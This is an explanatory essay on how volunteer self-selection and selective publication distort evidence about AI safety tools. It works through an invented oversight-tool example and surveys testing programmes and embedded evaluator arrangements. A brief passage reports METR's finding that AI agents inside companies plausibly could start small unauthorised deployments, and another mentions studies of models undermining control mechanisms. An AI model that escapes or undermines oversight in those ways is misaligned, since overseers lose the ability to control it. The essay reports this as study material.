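# What early adopters' results can show about AI safety tools in ordinary use

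## What results from volunteer teams are asked to show

An AI safety tool is software or a procedure meant to catch or prevent harmful errors, such as a monitor that flags suspicious actions or a suite of tests that a system must pass before release. Developers can try these tools in a laboratory, but how well they work in daily use depends on the teams that run them. Most field evidence comes from volunteer teams, which chose to use a tool or to join a study of it. The group that someone wants a conclusion about is called the target population, and it is usually larger than the group of volunteers. If a company is deciding whether to require a tool in every department, its target population is all its departments, including those that would have declined the tool.

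Researchers in medicine, economics and education encountered this mismatch decades before anyone was testing AI tools, and most of the terms for it come from those fields. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented example.

### An invented case

Suppose 1,000 teams run coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software with little supervision. A vendor offers all of them an oversight tool that checks what the agents do, and 100 teams volunteer. Every team runs the same number of tasks. The outcome is the number of serious incidents, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, per 1,000 tasks.

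Without the tool, the volunteers would have 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks and the other 900 teams would have 10. These rates are the groups' baseline risks. With the tool, the volunteers have 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks. In practice, nobody would know the volunteers' baseline risk, because nobody can observe them working without the tool during the months when they are using it.

The incident logs show 2 serious incidents among users and 10 among non-users. The volunteers would have had only 4 without the tool, perhaps because careful teams sign up sooner, so the tool prevented 2 incidents. The other 6 in the gap come from a difference between the groups that existed before the tool was adopted. An analyst who has only the logs sees the whole gap of 8, which makes the tool appear to prevent 80% of serious incidents.

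Economists write this split in the notation of potential outcomes, as Angrist and Pischke do in their textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal*:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A=1] + (E[Y₀ | A=1] − E[Y₀ | A=0])

Y is a team's actual incident rate. A is 1 if the team adopted the tool and 0 if it did not. Y₁ is the rate the team would have with the tool, and Y₀ is the rate it would have without it. Every team has both a Y₁ and a Y₀, but its logs record only one of them. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among teams where", so E[Y₀ | A=1] is the average rate that adopters would have had without the tool.

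The left-hand side is the difference between users and non-users, 2 − 10 = −8. The first term on the right is the effect on adopters, 2 − 4 = −2. The term in parentheses is selection bias, which is the difference in baseline risk between the two groups, 4 − 10 = −6.

Selection bias can also run the other way and make a useful tool look harmful. Angrist and Pischke's example is a 2005 US health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79 and everyone else 2.07, more likely because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill. Similarly, if the 100 volunteers had been unusually accident-prone teams with a baseline of 14 incidents, and the tool had still prevented 2, users would have logged 12 incidents and non-users 10.

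### From the volunteers to all 1,000 teams

Correcting the −8 to −2 answers a question about 100 teams. Suppose now that the tool would prevent 2.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks in the other 900, taking them from 10 to 7.5. The population effect is the average change if every team had the tool. It weights each group's effect by the group's share of the population, an identity that Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets as an exercise:

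population effect = P(A=1) × E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A=1] + P(A=0) × E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A=0]

P(A=1) is the share of teams that adopted, here 0.1, and P(A=0) is the share that did not, 0.9. The result is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −2.45.

| Teams | Incidents per 1,000 tasks without the tool | With the tool | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 volunteers | 4 | 2 | −2 | −50% |
| 900 others | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −25% |
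| All 1,000 | 9.4 | 6.95 | −2.45 | −26% |

An absolute effect is the difference between two rates, and a relative effect is that difference as a share of the baseline. The tool would prevent 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks among the volunteers and 2.45 across the population, so the volunteers' result slightly understates the absolute effect. It greatly overstates the relative effect, which is 50% among the volunteers and 26% across the population. Both calculations are correct, but the volunteers start from a lower baseline, so a smaller number of prevented incidents is a larger share of it.

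The choice matters when a planner uses the volunteers' results to forecast.If the planner assumes the same percentage reduction, the forecast is that the tool will halve the overall rate of 9.4 incidents per 1,000 tasks. That would be 4.7 fewer incidents, almost twice the true figure, whereas assuming the same difference gives 2 fewer, which is much closer. The difference works better only because of these particular numbers. If the tool had halved incidents everywhere, the percentage forecast would have been exactly right and the other badly wrong. Each forecast assumes that one of the two quantities stays the same from one group to the other, and the planner cannot determine which one does from volunteer data alone.

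The absolute scale is usually more useful for a decision about cost. If each team runs 1,000 tasks a month, giving the tool to everyone prevents 2,450 incidents a month, only 200 of them in the volunteer teams.

### Internal and external validity

The two corrections, from −8 to −2 and from −2 to −2.45, address internal and external validity respectively. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), called a study internally valid if the treatment caused the difference observed in it. External validity concerns the populations, settings and kinds of treatment to which the finding extends. Reading −8 as the tool's effect is therefore a failure of internal validity, while reading −2 as the effect on all 1,000 teams is a failure of external validity, though a small one in this case.

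The standard remedy for the first failure is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Suppose the vendor draws lots among the 100 volunteers, so that 50 get the tool at once and 50 wait. Both groups are volunteers, and both would have about 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks without the tool. Allowing for chance variation, the trial should find about 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks in the group with the tool and 4 in the group still waiting. Ding stresses that drawing lots balances the potential outcomes themselves, which is a stronger guarantee than balancing the characteristics the researchers measured. The analyst therefore does not need to know why volunteers have fewer incidents.

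Drawing lots among volunteers does nothing about the 900 teams outside the trial. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, give the size of the remaining error. With N units in the population and n in the study, the population effect differs from the effect in the study by

(N − n)/N × (effect outside the study − effect inside the study)

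Here that is 0.9 × (−2.5 − (−2)) = −0.45, the change from −2 to −2.45. The error is zero if the study includes every team, if the tool has the same average effect inside and outside the study, or if the researchers care only about the studied teams. Choosing the study's teams at random from the whole population makes the error zero on average over many draws, though not necessarily in any single one. People easily confuse this random sampling with random assignment, and a trial among volunteers has only random assignment.

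Imai and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two studies of breast cancer surgery. One was a randomised trial of 237 women who had agreed to take part and could travel to the US National Institutes of Health for follow-up visits. The other used records of about 5,000 patients in ordinary practice, who had not been randomly assigned a treatment. The trial had the better claim to internal validity, but the records covered a far more typical group. The trial found similar survival after the two operations, and the records showed the same in the broader population. A result from willing participants can therefore hold more widely, though here it took a second set of data to find that out.

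Campbell and Stanley had described the volunteer problem similarly. They imagined a researcher whom nine school systems turn down before a tenth agrees. The tenth, they wrote, almost certainly has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the average school. If that raises the scores of treated and untreated pupils equally, a comparison between them is still sound. But the result will mislead about other schools if something about this one makes the treatment work better. In the invented case, the gap of 0.5 in the tool's effect creates this problem, while the gap of 6 in baseline risk does not.

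However, their reassurance holds only for absolute effects. If the tool prevented exactly 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks in every team, the volunteers' trial would estimate the absolute effect correctly for everyone. But the relative reduction would be 50% among volunteers, whose baseline is 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks, and only 20% among the other teams, whose baseline is 10. Randomisation stops the difference in baseline risk from distorting the absolute effect, but the relative reduction still depends on baseline risk because it is calculated by dividing by it.

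Campbell and Stanley also saw a more fundamental difference between internal and external validity. Researchers can use probability theory to work out how likely chance is to have produced a difference within a study, but no similar logic justifies generalizing beyond the study, which always rests on a guess about which circumstances matter.

Researchers have begun to apply the same scheme to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. It uses early adopters as its example of selection bias because they tend to be more skilled or motivated than non-adopters. In studies without randomisation, this difference inflates the apparent benefit of AI. The paper separately discusses which people, tasks and model versions a result extends to, and advises readers to treat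 a single study as evidence about one configuration.

### Efficacy, effectiveness and pragmatic trials

Medicine has a second pair of terms, efficacy and effectiveness, for results under different conditions of use. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) takes them from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so in usual care. Haynes judged that almost all clinical trials measure efficacy. They typically enroll patients who are at high risk from the disease and likely to follow the treatment and respond to it.

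Like those patients, the volunteers in the invented case are willing to take part, but they are at lower risk. A drug trial that enrols high-risk patients has many bad outcomes to prevent, which tends to enlarge the absolute effect, whereas a safety tool that attracts careful teams has few. In many drug trials it is reasonable to assume that selected participants make the treatment look more effective, but that assumption can mislead when the participants are organisations with good safety records.

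Trials designed to measure effectiveness are called pragmatic, and those designed to measure efficacy are called explanatory. Schwartz and Lellouch coined both terms in 1967, according to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (2026). *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (2025) retells one of their examples, in which patients take a drug for 30 days to make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the comparison group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy, so that the drug is the only difference. In a pragmatic trial, the comparison group starts radiotherapy at once, as it would in ordinary care, so the result reflects both the drug's benefit and any harm from the delay. Similarly, a trial of an oversight tool can compare it with no checking at all, or with the code review teams already do, counting the time the tool takes away from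 that review.

Most trials fall between the two poles. A rating scheme called PRECIS-2 scores a trial on nine features, including who is eligible, how the researchers recruit, how much extra support participants get and how strictly they must follow the protocol. A trial can thus be close to routine practice in how staff use a tool and still consist entirely of volunteers. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, propose adapting PRECIS-2 to studies of how organisations take up new practices, because such studies often fail to specify their conditions and vary widely in how closely they reflect routine practice. They note that studies under ideal conditions may involve motivated, well-resourced organisations already inclined to change, and that even effectiveness studies often bring extra training or monitoring that ordinary practice lacks.

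The labels on published trials are a poor guide to how closely the trials resembled ordinary practice. *Differences between the real and the desired worlds*, a survey of 844 randomised trials, scored about 44% as moderately close to ordinary practice and almost the same share as moderately close to ideal conditions, although most of the trials used the word "efficacy". *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* notes that "pragmatic" originally had a technical meaning narrower than that of "effectiveness", and that researchers in that field now seem to use the two as synonyms.

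An "effect" can also mean the effect of using a tool or the effect of offering it, and the difference matters especially when the tool is voluntary. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* ties efficacy to the people who receive a treatment and effectiveness to the people who are offered it. If the vendor offers the oversight tool to all 1,000 teams and only the 100 volunteers switch it on, the average incident rate falls from 9.4 to 9.2, so the effect of the offer is −0.2. The population effect of −2.45 is the effect if every team used the tool.

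### Three claims

A good result from volunteers might support the claim that the tool can work, that it worked here, or that it will work in general. In *Will this policy work for you?* (2010), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright similarly distinguished between "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". She complained that advocates of randomised trials conflate these claims, sometimes within one sentence, although trials are especially good only at showing that something works somewhere.

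Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health care with teaching mothers how to nourish their children. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people. World Bank evaluators credited it and other nutrition programmes there with half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition. Bangladesh copied the design, but after six years Save the Children UK found malnutrition just as common inside the programme areas as outside them, even though carers inside knew more about looking after children. Although the programme worked in Tamil Nadu, its success there was weak evidence that it would work in Bangladesh.

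The easiest claim to support is that a tool can work. One sound comparison is enough, even if the vendor's engineers sat beside the staff. The claim that it worked here means that the tool caused the 100 volunteers to have 2 fewer incidents per 1,000 tasks under the conditions in which they used it. A trial among the volunteers can show this, but the incident logs alone are not enough to establish that the tool caused the difference.

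The claim that the tool will work in general is mostly about 900 teams that nobody has studied. Even if the analyst knew that the effect on volunteers was exactly −2, the population effect could be as small as −0.2, if the tool did nothing for the other teams, or as large as −9.2, if it prevented all their incidents. It could even be positive, meaning more incidents, if the tool flooded busy staff with false alarms and real warnings went unread. Narrowing that range requires data on the other teams or an argument for why the tool should work similarly for them. A single team deciding whether to install the tool faces Cartwright's "for us" question. The population average of −2.45 only partly answers it, since the team may be nothing like the average.

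*Principles and Guidelines* offers reviewers a template for limiting a claim to what the evidence supports. For the invented trial, it would read roughly like this: among teams that volunteered, assignment to the oversight tool reduced serious incidents by an estimated 2 per 1,000 agent tasks, with a stated margin of error, compared with teams still waiting for it, over the months of the trial; extending this to teams that declined would take further evidence.

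## How teams come to be in the evidence

In the invented case, the vendor offered its oversight tool to all 1,000 teams, and the analyst had incident logs from all 100 that accepted. Field evidence usually comes from a narrower group. A team must hear of the tool, apply to use it or to join a study, be accepted by the vendor or regulator running the programme, stay to the end, and allow its results to be published. Each of these five steps removes some teams, usually not at random.

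Each filter acts only on the teams that passed the one before, so the share of teams that reach the evidence is a product:

P(in the evidence) = P(hears) × P(applies | hears) × P(accepted | applies) × P(stays | accepted) × P(publishes | stays)

Mild selection at each step can therefore make the evidence very lopsided. Suppose half of all teams are well staffed and half are overstretched, and a well-staffed team is 1.5 times as likely as an overstretched one to pass each filter. If applying were the only filter, 60% of the teams in the evidence would be well staffed. After five such filters, a well-staffed team would be about 7.6 times (1.5⁵) as likely to appear, and 88% of the teams in the evidence would be well staffed.

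### Hearing of the tool and applying

News of a tool tends to travel through vendors' customer lists, professional networks and regulators' announcements, so the first filter on the evidence removes teams with few such contacts. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot may be an example. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot, which began in February 2025 and paired organisations that use generative AI applications with specialist firms that test them. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Singaporean firms may have been more likely to hear of the pilot, or they may have had more reason to apply. A list of participants cannot separate the two explanations.

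The best-known classification of early and late adopters comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), he treated the dates on which people adopt something new as a bell curve and cut the curve at fixed distances from the average date. Those who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average are "innovators", about 2.5% of the total. The next 13.5% are "early adopters", followed by an "early majority" of 34%, a "late majority" of 34% and "laggards", the last 16%. If all 1,000 invented teams eventually adopted the tool and the 100 volunteers were the first, the volunteers would consist of 25 innovators and 75 of the 135 early adopters.

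These percentages follow from where Rogers cut the curve, so they don't show why anyone adopted early. It is circular to call a team an early adopter because it signed up in the first month, and then say it signed up quickly because it is an early adopter. In *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations* (2004), a review of how new practices spread in health care, Greenhalgh and colleagues similarly found that people had widely misused the categories as explanations, with little empirical support. Rogers also collected evidence on how earlier and later adopters differ, for example in education and in contact with outside sources of information, but those findings are separate from the categories. The scheme also leaves out teams that never adopt, although they belong to the target population.

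The date of adoption is a poor guide to bias because teams that adopt at the same time can have very different baseline risks. One team may sign up in the first month because an agent has just deleted its database, and another because it has two engineers with time to spare. Rogers's scheme puts both in the same category.

What a team expects to gain helps explain why it takes part. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on the regulatory problems of AI medical devices. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* told companies that taking part might reduce an innovative product's risks before launch and ease its later route to market. This offer attracts firms with a product close to sale and staff to spare for the paperwork. It is less useful to a hospital that built a small tool for its own use, or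 to a firm that expects an awkward result.

The AI Live Testing programme of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, is also aimed at firms ready to deploy AI systems with real users, according to the trade association techUK in *FCA opens second cohort applications for AI live testing* (2026). In Singapore, almost all the AI applications in the pilot were already in production, mostly with people checking or supervising them. Projects abandoned as too unreliable were therefore largely absent, although they would help show how often AI applications go wrong.

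A company can also volunteer one product for evaluation and decline to submit the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute on evaluations of advanced models. But it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A table of the institute's pre-release results would therefore omit that model.

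### Being accepted

The third filter is selection by organisers, who rarely want a random sample. *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that Singapore's organisers asked for expressions of interest and then confirmed who would take part. The pilot included 17 organisations that had deployed an application and 16 testing firms. Some deployers and testers had already paired up, and the foundation matched the rest. An application could therefore be included only if its owner agreed to have it tested and a testing firm agreed to test it.

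The MHRA chose more deliberately. According to its announcement of the selection, applicants to the first round had to show that their device could benefit patients, was novel and raised a regulatory problem ready for testing. From the eligible products, the MHRA chose a portfolio that would "maximise the breadth of learning", as its *AI Airlock pilot call for applications* put it. One of the five products it picked was a Philips Medical Systems tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report, which raised the problem of how to find test data covering a wide enough range of patients.

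This method gives unusual products a better chance of selection than ordinary ones. If nine applicants brought similar tools for reading chest X-rays and one brought something new, a portfolio might include one of each. The new product would then be half of the evidence, although it was only a tenth of the applications. This helps someone looking for gaps in the rules, but an average over the selected products would not represent the applicants or the market.

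Of the three programmes, the FCA's considered the wider population most explicitly. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Feedback Statement 25/5 AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that the FCA planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each and said it might accept more, depending on the range of uses submitted and how representative they were of UK financial services. The first cohort's seven members were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second has eight members, and FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) names Barclays, Experian, UBS and GoCardless among them.

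Scottish Widows, a part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears in both cohorts, so the 15 places went to 14 firms. A second appearance helps show how one firm's methods develop, but it adds little about firms that have never applied. The firms include large banks and small technology companies, but a range of sizes is not enough to make them representative, because a small firm that seeks out its regulator may differ from one that avoids it.

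The number of rejected applicants would help show how selective this filter is, since a list of accepted firms could come from an organiser that rejected almost nobody or almost everybody. The FCA (2026) reported that applications to two related services, its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, rose by 49% in a year. This suggests growing demand for the FCA's help, but it does not show what share of applicants AI Live Testing accepted.

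### Staying to the end

Teams leave programmes because they run out of time or money, because a product changes, or because early results are disappointing. The last reason damages the evidence most, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason applied. Companies entering the AI Airlock had to commit to its full duration, but one of the five, Lenus Health, withdrew. A note dated 28 February 2025 in the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* (2024) records the withdrawal but gives no reason. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), published that October, contains four case studies.

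A single dropout matters in a group this small. Suppose four of the five products in a programme finish, and all four pass their tests. The success rate is 100% among finishers, but 80% among all the products that started if the dropout would have failed. With one dropout among 100 products, the same uncertainty would be one percentage point. Readers of the MHRA's note can at least see how many products dropped out.

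Early in 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. The report therefore names only the companies that stayed, and readers cannot tell from the list whether any others started and left.

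METR itself disclosed that companies could leave silently. Its report still concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, though not to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The option to leave silently evidently did not limit the findings to good news, but it makes them hard to extend to companies outside the group.

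### AI companies that admit outside assessors

METR's exercise belongs with the testing programmes because outside assessment is also a procedure for catching harmful errors, and companies that take part volunteer to do so. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and began admitting embedded assessors, who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. The comparison fits the access better than it fits how the evaluator was selected, since a large bank cannot turn its examiners away. Anthropic had committed to outside assessment the month before and had signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

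A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Individual agreements add further conditions, which the assessors have described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), quotes the publication terms of the Anthropic agreement.

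| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk team has | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say whether it finds a redaction justified. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI decides on requests for more. | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. |
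| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it. |

The terms limit what is studied and made public within a participating company, as well as which companies take part. Transluce will study at least one internal model and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see findings only about released models. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That run is a sensible place to look for danger, but it may also be the one OpenAI's staff watch most closely, in which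 case a good result would be weaker evidence about routine runs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the OpenAI agreements because the company made them voluntarily. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he argued that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give assessors the same access as an employee. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

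Two publications from November 2026 show how such terms can work in practice. For both, Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data and had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the preset categories in the October announcement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company that volunteered for assessment therefore allowed an outsider to disagree with it in public.

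The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this would keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence they would most want to check.

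### Allowing results to appear

Even a perfect trial among volunteers can mislead if only some of its results become public. Suppose half of the 100 invented volunteer teams record 4 fewer serious incidents per 1,000 tasks after installing the tool and the other half record no change. The average is 2 fewer. If 40 of the teams that improved and only 10 of those that didn't agree to publish, the published average is (40 × 4 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 3.2 fewer, an overstatement of 60%. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, and even if the tool works equally well for every team, because some teams will have fewer incidents by chance.

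Researchers can measure this distortion directly only if they can obtain all the results, including unpublished ones. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this for "nudges", small changes to letters, forms or reminders meant to alter what people do. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), they compared all 126 randomised trials that two large US nudge units had run for government, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals.

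| Set of trials | Average increase in the desired behaviour | Relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Everything the two units ran | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

The journals' average was about six times as large. Part of the gap came from real differences in the topics covered and the kinds of nudge used. But DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by the small size of many journal trials, explained about 70% of the gap.

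Small trials make the problem worse because chance affects their estimates more. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points, and a trial of it has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. An increase is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the estimate is about 5.9 points or more. If journals accept only significant increases, every published estimate from such trials will be at least four times the true effect, even though each trial was properly randomised. Most pilots of AI safety tools involve few organisations, so their published results can be exaggerated in the same way whenever a good result makes publication more likely.

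The nudge comparison isolates the effect of the final filter reasonably well, but its data still passed through the earlier ones. The units ran their trials with public bodies that had agreed to take part, so the 1.4-point average is complete for cooperating agencies but may not hold for the rest of government.

Assessors can also withhold single sentences. METR wrote that in its assessment of the four companies it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editorial care, but if assessors are less strict with weak favourable claims, each omission makes the published picture slightly more favourable.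 Apollo Research and Transluce have secured the right to explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers can learn where evidence is missing even though they still can't see it.

Health care shows what a literature can look like after passing through all the filters. *Impact of Health Information Technology on Quality, Efficiency, and Costs of Medical Care* (Chaudhry, Wang and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 257 studies of systems such as electronic records and software that advises doctors on treatment. About a quarter came from four academic institutions that had built their own systems. Only nine evaluated the kind of multifunctional commercial system that a typical hospital would have to buy.

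The four institutions had good results, including closer adherence to clinical guidelines and fewer medication errors. Chaudhry and colleagues accepted these results as proof that the technology could improve care, but thought it unclear whether other institutions could achieve the same benefits or at what cost. This gap in the evidence can arise without selective publication. An institution that designs its own software and employs researchers to study it will produce many papers, while a hospital that buys a product and struggles with it may produce none. Counting studies then exaggerates the breadth of the evidence, because even sixty papers from the same four institutions provide little evidence about ordinary hospitals.

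### What the programmes promised

The organisers of the Singapore and UK programmes can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they were trying to learn how to test AI systems and did not promise to estimate the average effect of testing. The AI Verify Foundation described its pilot as an attempt to fill a gap in application testing by drawing on practitioners' experience, ["not through academic research"](#). The pilot aimed to inform future standards, support a market for testing services and guide developers of testing tools.

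The measurements match those aims. Testers looked for faults in particular applications, and the starter kit that followed covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to manipulated inputs. Such a test can show that an application leaks data, but finding out how many incidents testing prevents would require a comparison with similar, untested applications.

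A varied, hand-picked group can be better than a random one for learning how to test. One application that fails in an unexpected way proves that the failure is possible, and a tester who has seen it can look for it elsewhere. One practical lesson comes from the Singapore pilot, which found that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. If willing and well-prepared organisations still needed experts throughout, less prepared ones probably will too. In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA cautioned that the Airlock's tests and reports were only a snapshot of the companies' continuing validation work.

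All three programmes have continued after their first group of participants. Singapore turned its pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025, which organisations can join when they are ready, and its 2026 case studies range from recruitment to legal services, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The MHRA selected seven tools for its second phase and has opened a third to a broader range of applicants, including academics, according to its *AI Airlock* page. The FCA's second cohort is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, with an evaluation report to follow in the first quarter of 2027.

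The defence weakens when lessons from volunteers become rules or standards for everyone. The MHRA expects the Airlock's findings to influence its guidance on AI medical devices, and Singapore's organisers want theirs to contribute to testing standards. The guidance and standards will also cover firms that never heard of the programmes, declined to apply or dropped out. A regulator weighing the costs and benefits of a testing requirement needs to know what testing would achieve in those firms, which the programmes were not designed to measure.

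## Why volunteers' incident records differ even if the tool does nothing

If the oversight tool in the invented case had no effect, the 100 volunteer teams would still have 4 serious incidents per 1,000 tasks and the other 900 teams would have 10. Comparing their logs would therefore make a useless tool appear to prevent 60% of incidents.

Adopters tend to have better incident records even if the tool does nothing, for example because careful teams sign up sooner. This tendency can be called the healthy-adopter effect. The term is not established and has no settled literature, but the idea extends to organisations two effects that epidemiologists have long studied in patients.

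### Healthy users and healthy adherers

Healthy-user bias arises when people who use a treatment are healthier or more health-conscious than those who do not, which makes the treatment look better than it is. The Catalog of Bias' *Healthy User bias* describes two processes behind it: healthier people are more likely to start a treatment (the healthy-initiator effect), and people who keep taking it are healthier than those who stop (the healthy-adherer effect). Both could occur in organisations, since a team with spare engineers is more likely to install a monitor and to still be reading its alerts a year later.

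The same entry describes a study of flu vaccination in 72,527 older people. Vaccinated people had lower rates of death and of hospital admission for pneumonia or flu during the flu season, but they also had lower rates before the season began, when the vaccine could not yet have made a difference. An analyst can run the same check on a safety tool by comparing the incident records of future adopters with those of other teams in the months before installation.

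The bias can be large enough to hide harm. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from coronary heart disease, but randomised trials later did not find this protection, and large-scale trials found an increased risk.

### Faithful users of a placebo

The best-known demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial that enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. It compared several drugs with a placebo. Among men assigned to one of the drugs, clofibrate, those who took at least 80% of their capsules died much less often over five years than those who took fewer. This looked like evidence that clofibrate worked when patients actually took it. In 1980 the project's researchers made the same comparison among men assigned to the placebo, with the results that the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*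 reports:

| Assigned to | Five-year mortality, took at least 80% of capsules | Five-year mortality, took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

Nobody expects an inert capsule to prevent deaths, so the men who took it faithfully must have differed from the others in some other way. Overall mortality was 18.2% with clofibrate and 19.4% with the placebo, a difference chance could easily explain. In a later trial of aspirin in heart attack patients, mortality was also lower among those who took the placebo faithfully, at 5.1% compared with 22.0% among the other patients given the placebo.

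The difference may extend beyond health. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which better adherence was associated with fewer motor-vehicle and workplace accidents, which suggests that some people are more careful in general. If a vendor reports that the teams acting on the most alerts have the fewest incidents, the placebo result is a reason for caution, because the same pattern could appear with a tool that does nothing.

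The 1980 researchers tried to remove the difference by adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, such as medical history. The gap in the placebo group fell only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points, and many researchers concluded that such adjustment was futile. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the data and challenged that conclusion. The original analysis had treated a missed clinic visit as taking no capsules, but men were more likely to miss visits when they were close to death. Murray and Hernán used each man's last known adherence instead. They also adjusted for changes in health during the trial, such as new heart failure, by giving more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for their medical history. The gap shrank to 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

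*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), a further reanalysis, reports a main estimate of a 0.01-point gap, with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2. The data are consistent with no remaining difference but don't rule out a large one.

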